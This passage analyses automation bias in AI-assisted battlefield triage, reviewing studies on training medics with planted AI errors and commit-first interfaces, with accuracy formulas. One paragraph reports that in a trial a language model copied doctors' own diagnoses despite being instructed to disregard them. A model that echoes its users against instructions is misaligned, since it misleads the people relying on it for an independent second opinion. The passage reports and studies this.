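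Planted errors could also make medics reject good advice. Let p be the share of the aid's advice that is correct, D the number of points by which training lowers the acceptance of wrong advice, and R the number of points by which it raises the rejection of correct advice. If a medic who rejects wrong advice then gets the priority right, and one who rejects correct advice gets it wrong, training improves overall accuracy only when

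(1 − p) × D > p × R, or R < D × (1 − p) / p

In the spacecraft experiment, D was about 16 percentage points. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, the benefit would disappear if medics rejected correct advice 1.8 percentage points more often. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, it would disappear at 4 points. Medics could reject more correct advice before losing the benefit if the planted errors teach them to catch hidden bleeding, since undertriage there does more harm than overtriage.

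The goal is therefore to have medics check more without trusting less across the board. Trust in the spacecraft aid dropped sharply after its first failure and recovered only slowly. The residents' study is more reassuring, since residents who first saw wrong suggestions did no worse on later cases with correct ones.

Clinical researchers have so far mostly proposed this kind of training. *Do as AI say* (2021) suggests a set of test cases that would show doctors an aid's strengths and weaknesses before they use it, and calls the details an open question. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) recommends simulation with deliberately wrong AI advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), clinicians in a simulated ward received some unsafe advice, such as sharply raising the dose of a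 drug that increases blood pressure in a patient whose pressure was already high. The researchers recorded whether the clinicians rejected the advice or asked a senior colleague for help. Instructors could turn this test into a course by adding a debrief.

### A triage exercise with planted errors

A mock-up of the triage app that shows whatever the instructor chooses would be enough for a first version. Out of 20 casualties, the app could give two a wrong priority and give no alert while two others got worse. The wrong priorities might be Level I for a man bleeding into his belly and an old reading left on the screen after the medic moved the monitor to someone else. For several other casualties, the app should be right and the medic's first impression wrong, as with a calm, talkative man whose Level III reading is accurate, so that medics can't pass by ignoring the app.

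Four errors in 20 is more than a good aid should make, and instructors should say so in the debrief. Planting four is still useful because a medic who normally misses half of such errors has a 50% chance of catching a single planted one, but only a 6% chance of catching all four.

Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student had decided about the final diagnosis, and asked what the student had looked at and seen. Their 11 commission errors had different causes, which would need different training:

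| Why the student accepted the wrong diagnosis | Students | The same mistake in triage |
|---|---|---|
| Did not check all the necessary readings | 6 | The medic never presses on the casualty's belly |
| Checked them, but apparently did not take in the result | 4 | The medic feels cold skin and can't recall it a minute later |
| Apparently noticed the conflict and accepted the diagnosis anyway | 1 | The medic reports a tense belly but goes with Level I |

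An instructor could likewise ask, right after the medic tags a casualty, what the medic checked and found. A medic who skipped a check needs to practice the sequence until it is automatic. One who felt the cold skin but didn't register it might do better saying each finding aloud. A medic who noticed the tense belly but deferred to the screen needs to learn that a Level I reading proves little when the body shows signs of bleeding.

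Any schedule for repeating the exercise would be a guess. The spacecraft students met their last wrong diagnosis within about two hours of the first, but a medic might use a good aid for months between mistakes. Among the students who had seen an early failure, two of the 22 who then had 20 correct diagnoses accepted the final wrong one, compared with none of the 22 who had 5. That difference could easily be chance, but it would also be expected if the lesson wears off as the aid keeps getting things right.

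## Interfaces that ask for the medic's judgment first

Software designers can influence how medics use a triage aid on real casualties by choosing when it shows its advice. A commit-first interface hides its triage category until the medic has recorded their own. Experiments with online volunteers, veterinary radiologists and hospital doctors, but not combat medics, suggest that this makes people less likely to follow wrong advice but also less likely to accept good advice.

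### How the design works

For a triage aid, the sequence would be:

1. The medic examines the casualty while the sensors take their readings.
2. The medic records a category, such as urgent, priority or routine.
3. The screen shows the aid's category.
4. The medic keeps the first answer or changes it, and the software saves both.

Asking for the medic's judgment first is mainly meant to keep the AI's advice from anchoring the first look. In the invented case of the truck driver with a torn spleen and normal vital signs, a medic who sees the reassuring Level I reading before touching him may never press on his belly. Having to choose a category first gives the medic a reason to press, and the medic can then weigh the reading against a sore belly.

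The other purpose is to record how accurately medics triage without help. If the software saves only the final category, nobody can tell whether the medic or the machine got it right. A unit could use the first answers to look for skill loss.

That record has two weaknesses. An instructor can score first answers from a drill at once, but the right priority for a real casualty may become clear only after surgeons find out what was wrong, and sometimes it never does. Medics who know the aid is about to answer may also look less carefully than they would without it, so their first answers could understate what they can do alone.

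### Cognitive forcing

Researchers call this kind of design cognitive forcing, because it makes people think before they accept an easy answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, diagnostic time-outs and having to consider another diagnosis before accepting the first.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this approach with advice from a simulated AI. They recruited 260 people through an online marketplace for small paid jobs and analyzed the answers of 199 after exclusions. Participants looked at pictures of meals and were asked to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals.

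Some participants had no AI, and some saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs. In the commit-first version, they answered alone and could then revise. In another version, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked for it, and in a third they had to wait 30 seconds. This is how often people removed the right ingredient:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
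|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right (worked out from the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing people to think recovered a little under half of the accuracy they had lost to wrong advice. They agreed with the AI's wrong choice 48% of the time, compared with 64% when they saw the advice immediately. But they also seem to have used correct advice less, so their overall accuracy was no better.

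Whether the forcing designs improve accuracy overall depends on how often the AI is right. On these figures, they raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 when it was right, so the gains and losses cancel out when the AI is right 79% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the designs would have lowered accuracy by two to three points, assuming people treated the better aid the same way, which they may not.

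The table pools all three forcing designs, so the experiment is also weaker evidence for commit-first than it appears. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the designs. If a 30-second wait works about as well as recording an answer, a medic might get much of the benefit while the sensors settle, with no extra step, although waiting leaves no record of the medic's own judgment.

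Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the simple ones, and the designs they trusted and preferred less tended to produce better answers when the AI was wrong. People who enjoy hard thinking also gained more, though the difference could be chance. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who got both the ingredient and its best replacement right rose from 2% to 11%, compared with a rise from 3% to 6% among the rest. A unit that adopted a commit-first interface might therefore see the least improvement in the medics who most readily defer to the AI.

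### Who reads first

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided whether each of 33 findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's findings with the image, while the other eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's findings.

The eight who committed first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those where they and the AI had disagreed. On the findings that experts agree about most, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the group that saw the AI's answers from the start. When the AI was right, the committed group did slightly worse (94% against 96%). Overall, the groups scored 90% and 91%, while the AI alone scored 94%. None of these gaps between the groups is large compared with the uncertainty in a study of 19 people.

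Some of this resistance was sensible, because only about half of the findings the AI flagged were really there. But the radiologists who committed first were also less inclined to ask for help. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 9% of cases, compared with 22% in the other group. A medic usually has no colleague to ask, and the closest equivalent is to examine the casualty again. If committing to an answer makes people less willing to check it, this design could discourage medics from doing the second examination needed to find hidden bleeding.

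The AI's answer, when shown first, influenced the radiologists mainly on less serious findings. When the AI flagged a critical finding, the two groups reported it about equally often (67% and 65%). This result is reassuring for casualties who are obviously dying, but medics need the most help with those who look well.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent trial comparing doctors who see an AI's answer before giving their own with doctors who see it after. Seventy US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a version of the language model GPT-4. In one group, 27 doctors saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. In the other, 43 doctors first answered using conventional sources, such as Google and the medical database PubMed,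 then saw the AI's response and could revise their answers. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

The doctors averaged 85% with AI as a first opinion, 82% with AI as a second opinion and 75% with conventional sources alone. The 75% is the average of the second-opinion group's answers before they saw the AI's, so their improvement to 82% may come partly from reconsidering the case. The 85% came from different doctors, so comparisons with it are also less exact.

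The two AI groups did not differ significantly in overall score. Doctors who saw the AI first scored an estimated 3 points higher, with a range from 8 points higher to 2 points lower. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point gap, so it may have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). If anything, these results suggest that showing the advice first works better.

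That result is weak evidence about protection from bad advice, because Everett and colleagues did not plant wrong advice and the AI scored about 90% by itself, well above the doctors. A person working with a better partner usually gains by listening early. Still, the doctors who committed first were quite willing to revise, unlike the veterinary radiologists. After they saw the AI's answer, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

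In the trial, the AI also seemed to copy the doctors, even though the researchers had instructed it to disregard their input. Doctors who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. A triage aid that copied the medic in this way would not offer a real second opinion.

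APPRAISE avoids this problem because it uses only vital signs. Field AI Triage is more exposed because the medic dictates a description of the wounds. A medic who has already decided that a casualty's injuries are minor may leave out the dented truck door. Designers could at least keep the medic's recorded category out of the model's input.

### Reading order under time pressure

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated what share of the cells in 20 tissue images were cancerous. They worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true share, a threshold for one kind of genetic test.

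In 7% of the AI-assisted judgments, an expert who had been right alone ended up wrong after seeing a wrong prediction. Some of those answers might have changed anyway, since someone who estimates 24% one week may estimate 27% two weeks later. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger and led the experts to give the AI more weight. More experienced experts, and those who had been more confident working alone, relied on the AI less.

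Rosbach's experts had two weeks between their own judgment and the advice, so this was not a commit-first interface. But the researchers also describe a measure, weight of advice, that helps in thinking about one. It divides how far a person moves by how far away the advice was:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If an expert first estimates 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 26%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.3. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that found a typical weight of about 0.3, and a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk that found 0.54. A medic choosing a triage category can't compromise this way and has to switch or stay, so the comparable measure is how often medics switch when they disagree with the aid.

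Time pressure seems to strengthen whichever answer came first. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two experiments with non-experts that fit this pattern. When people saw a prediction first, those with more time were better at moving away from a wrong one. When people answered before seeing the advice, those with more time were more willing to accept it. A rushed medic who answers first will therefore probably keep that answer, right or wrong. In a third experiment, on choosing medication under time pressure, people who saw advice first answered faster than those who saw it second, with similar accuracy.

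Mastrianni and colleagues then ran the experiment closest to triage. Thirty-five surgeons and emergency and critical care clinicians listened to reports of about 90 seconds on 12 injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or a neurosurgical procedure. They had 30 more seconds after each report to finish their answers. In half of the cases, recommendations appeared when the report ended, and a quarter of those recommendations were wrong.

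The software did not require an answer first, but most clinicians had one by the time the recommendation appeared. In a third of the decisions, they had already settled on an answer and moved on to the next patient. These trauma clinicians seldom changed their answers, but they did so more often when the advice was correct. According to the published counts, they switched from a wrong answer after correct advice in 15 of 66 decisions (23%), and from a right answer after wrong advice in 2 of 31 (6%).

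Clinicians were more likely to be right with recommendations than without AI (odds ratio 1.8), and they took no longer. Their answers were right about 64% to 68% of the time with recommendations and 56% without AI, but the switches they made after the advice appeared raised accuracy by only about 3 points. Some of the rest of the gain may come from clinicians who waited for the advice before answering, and some may be chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how often people switch than of how much a late recommendation helps.

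### Electrocardiograms that the reader marks first

Another way to keep people thinking is to have them describe what they see and let the machine interpret it. *A decision support system and rule-based algorithm to augment the human interpretation* (Cairns, Bond and colleagues, 2017) presents an ECG program that prompts the reader to measure and describe each part of the tracing. The program then compares these notes with stored criteria and lists every diagnosis for which at least half of the criteria match.

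Forty-nine people, including junior doctors, students and ECG specialists, contributed 375 readings. They were right 51% of the time with the program and 43% with ordinary reading, a difference that could be chance. The 51% may be too high, because the paper's breakdown of readings by how many diagnoses the program suggested adds up to only 58 right out of 139, or 42%. Readings with the program took about six times as long (630 seconds against 109), although people sped up by about two minutes as they got used to it.

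The program could use only the information it was given, which didn't include the height of the main spike in the tracing, so it often missed an enlarged left ventricle, which doctors recognize partly by that height. Similarly, a triage model that works from a medic's description can't detect a tense belly if the medic never pressed on it. But a medic makes far fewer observations than an ECG reader, so describing them in a spoken line or two might provide the benefit without a sixfold delay.

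Highlighting parts of the tracing does the opposite, because it tells the reader where to look. In Grundgeiger and colleagues' comparison of written diagnoses and highlighted segments, physicians spent 50% of their viewing time on the relevant parts when the software highlighted them and 31% when it did not. Yet the written diagnosis improved their accuracy more, and 14 of the 23 physicians preferred it. They felt least in control of their decisions with the highlights, which many found distracting and hard to ignore. The researchers suggest showing support only on request, so that physicians can read the tracing in their usual way and then check their reading. In triage, this is a reason to withhold highlighted vital signs, as well as the suggested category, until the medic has answered.

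### How switching changes accuracy

Suppose a medic sorts 80% of casualties correctly and the aid 90%, and that their errors are independent. Out of 100 casualties, the medic is wrong and the aid right for 18 (20% × 90%), and the medic is right and the aid wrong for 8 (80% × 10%). If the medic switches to the aid's answer for half of each group, 9 casualties move to the correct category and 4 to a wrong one. The medic's accuracy rises from 80% to 85%.

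More generally, let m be the medic's accuracy and a the aid's. Let g be the share of good advice that the medic takes when the first answer was wrong, and b the share of bad advice taken when the first answer was right. Final accuracy is

m + g × (1 − m) × a − b × m × (1 − a)

With a medic at 80% and an aid at 90%, this gives:

| Switches to right advice | Switches to wrong advice | Final accuracy | Example |
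|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 90.0% | Medic copies the aid |
| 50% | 50% | 85.0% | Medic can't tell good advice from bad |
| 50% | 75% | 83.0% | Bad advice is more persuasive |
| 50% | 100% | 81.0% | Medic accepts all bad advice |
| 40% | 90% | 80.0% | Break-even |
| 25% | 75% | 78.5% | The aid does harm |
| 5% | 5% | 80.5% | Fogliato's overall rate |
| 23% | 6% | 83.6% | Mastrianni's rates |

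The medic loses accuracy only if they switch to wrong advice more than 2.25 times (18 / 8) as readily as to right advice. That could happen with hidden bleeding, because when the casualty is calm and talkative, a wrong "routine" rating from the tablet fits how he looks and a correct "urgent" rating looks like a false alarm.

When the medic switches equally often in both directions, the formula reduces to the switching rate times the difference in accuracy, here 0.5 × 10 points. The gain is then the same even if the medic and the aid tend to make errors on the same casualties. If the aid were right only 70% of the time, a medic who switches half the time would lose 5 points of accuracy.

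By these figures, a medic who copied the aid would score 90%, while one who committed first and then switched as rarely as the radiologists did would score 80.5%. If the aid is that much better and never stops working, committing first loses most of the aid's benefit. The case for committing first depends on medics telling good advice from bad, as the trauma clinicians seemed to, or on their need to keep their skills for when the aid stops working.

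Total accuracy also counts all errors equally. Suppose 30 of the 100 casualties are urgent, and the medic and the aid are each as accurate on urgent casualties as on the others. Alone, the medic would miss 6 urgent casualties and wrongly call 14 others urgent. If the medic always accepts the aid's advice to raise a priority and never accepts its advice to lower one, the medic would miss fewer than one urgent casualty but wrongly call about 20 others urgent. Total accuracy would still be 80%, even though undertriage would almost disappear.

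This is too optimistic, because both will tend to miss the same hidden bleeds. A unit short of helicopter seats might also reject the extra overtriage. But it suggests a sensible rule for the fourth step. The interface could let the medic raise a priority with one tap but ask for a fresh examination before lowering one.

### Seconds, gloves and token answers

The most obvious objection is delay, and the reading-order studies give mixed evidence on it. Fogliato's two groups each averaged about 190 seconds per image. Everett's doctors took 57 seconds longer per case when they went first, a difference that could be due to chance, and 92 seconds longer after the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed instructions. But Everett's cases took more than ten minutes each, so neither result shows how much time the extra step would add to a 30-second examination.

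A medic has to record a category for each casualty anyway, so commit-first changes the order of the work more than the amount. If the extra taps take three seconds per casualty, they add roughly a minute over 20 casualties. Disagreements add more time. If the medic is right 80% of the time and the aid 90%, they disagree on at least 26% of casualties, or about five out of 20. Re-examining those five for 30 seconds each takes roughly two and a half minutes. A medic who copied the aid would save that time but lose the chance to catch the aid's mistakes.

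These web and office experiments didn't address the problem of gloves. A touchscreen may not respond to a finger in a wet or bloody glove, and a medic might hit the wrong category. One large button for each category would help. Spoken entry, which Field AI Triage already uses for descriptions, would also help if it works amid gunfire and shouting. The software could also read the color of the tag as the medic attaches it to the casualty. Designers would need to test all of these with medics in full kit.

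Medics may also tap any category just to reveal the machine's. Even in Everett's trial, where doctors were supervised and paid, six of the 43 in the second-opinion group didn't always follow the procedure. Some, for example, pasted in the case without their own answer. A tired medic has stronger reasons to skip the step. The interface should have no preselected answer, and it could ask for one finding, such as "cold skin", along with the category. Instructors could also look for medics who give every casualty the same first category.

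Someone would have to review those records. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. But if commanders punished wrong first answers, medics would soon learn to glance at the monitor before answering or to tag everyone urgent. It would be better to use the records only to decide who needs more practice.

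The hardest objection to answer is that medics may stick to their first judgment even when it is wrong. Fogliato and colleagues cite research showing that people who reverse a decision tend to regret it more afterwards, even when the change improves the result. A display that reads "the aid disagrees: check skin, belly and breathing again" may work better than one that asks the medic to admit a mistake, because it gives the medic something to do, but that wording is a guess. The doctors in Everett's trial revised their answers much more often than the radiologists did. They had also seen the AI's reasons and a critique of their own answers, which suggests that reasons help, though a medic would need time to read a screen full of them.

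Medics can't record a judgment about casualties they haven't reached, so commit-first also doesn't help when colored pins decide who gets the first visit. Nor does it help with a casualty who gets worse an hour later, unless the software prompts the medic for a new judgment at each reassessment. It should never delay an alarm. If a casualty's blood pressure collapses before the medic has entered a first answer, the screen has to show it at once.

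### Using the step in training or for some casualties

These drawbacks are much smaller in training, where nobody dies because of a ten-second delay. The instructor knows the right priorities and can score both answers. A medic whose first answer is wrong but whose final answer is right needs more unaided practice, while one who switches from a right answer to a wrong one needs to practice rejecting bad advice.

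The instructor also has to supply the feedback, because comparing an answer with the AI's is apparently not enough to teach a skill. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment on nutrition decisions in which people learned nothing measurable from seeing the AI's recommendation after making their own choice, but did learn when they saw only its explanations.

In the field, the step is probably best used during the slower second pass, and only for people without an obvious life-threatening wound. A medic doesn't need a second opinion to put a tourniquet on a severed leg, and the aid is more likely to mislead when the injury is hidden. If eight of 20 casualties had no such obvious wound, the extra taps and about two re-examinations would take roughly a minute and a half in total.

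The software could instead ask for the medic's judgment first on a random sample of casualties, perhaps one in five. Medics who don't know when the next request is coming might keep up the habit of examining people first, though nobody has tested that. The software's advice would still anchor their first look at everyone else. Records of their own judgments would also build up slowly, because a medic might be asked about only four casualties in an event, and most medics see few events.

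Designers could also let the aid withhold advice when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. On cases where the AI was inaccurate, they were 63% accurate alone, 53% accurate with its advice, and 62% accurate when it withheld some predictions. However, with some predictions withheld, they also missed more patients who had the condition. In triage that means undertriage, so the aid must make clear that a blank screen does not mean the casualty is fine.

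A trial with medics would not need to be large. It could randomly assign medics to see the aid's category before or after recording their own, and have them all sort the same simulated casualties. Suppose medics accept wrong advice as often as Buçinca's volunteers, 64% of the time when they see it at once and 48% with a forcing design. The sample-size formula from the triage drills, adapted to compare two rates, then gives about 150 decisions with wrong advice in each group. If each medic does one exercise with four wrong priorities, each group needs about 37 medics, and somewhat more because errors by the same medic tend to be correlated. The trial should also count how often medics reject correct advice, record how many seconds each casualty takes, and test some medics in gloves.
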